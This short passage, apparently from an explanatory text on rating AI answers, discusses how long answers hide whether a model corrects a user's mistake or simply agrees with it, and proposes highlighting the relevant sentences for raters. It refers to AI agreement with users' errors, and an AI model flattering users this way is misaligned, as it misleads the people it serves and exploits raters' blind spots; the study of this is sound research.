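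This makes agreement harder for raters to detect. Two long answers may look equally informative even when only one contains a sentence correcting the user's mistake. The researchers used a language model to find candidate lines because searching whole answers for such phrases by hand would have taken too much time and effort. A rater with two minutes for each pair has the same difficulty without that help. Developers could highlight the sentences that respond to the user's claim, without suggesting which answer is better, and see whether raters then choose the correction more often.
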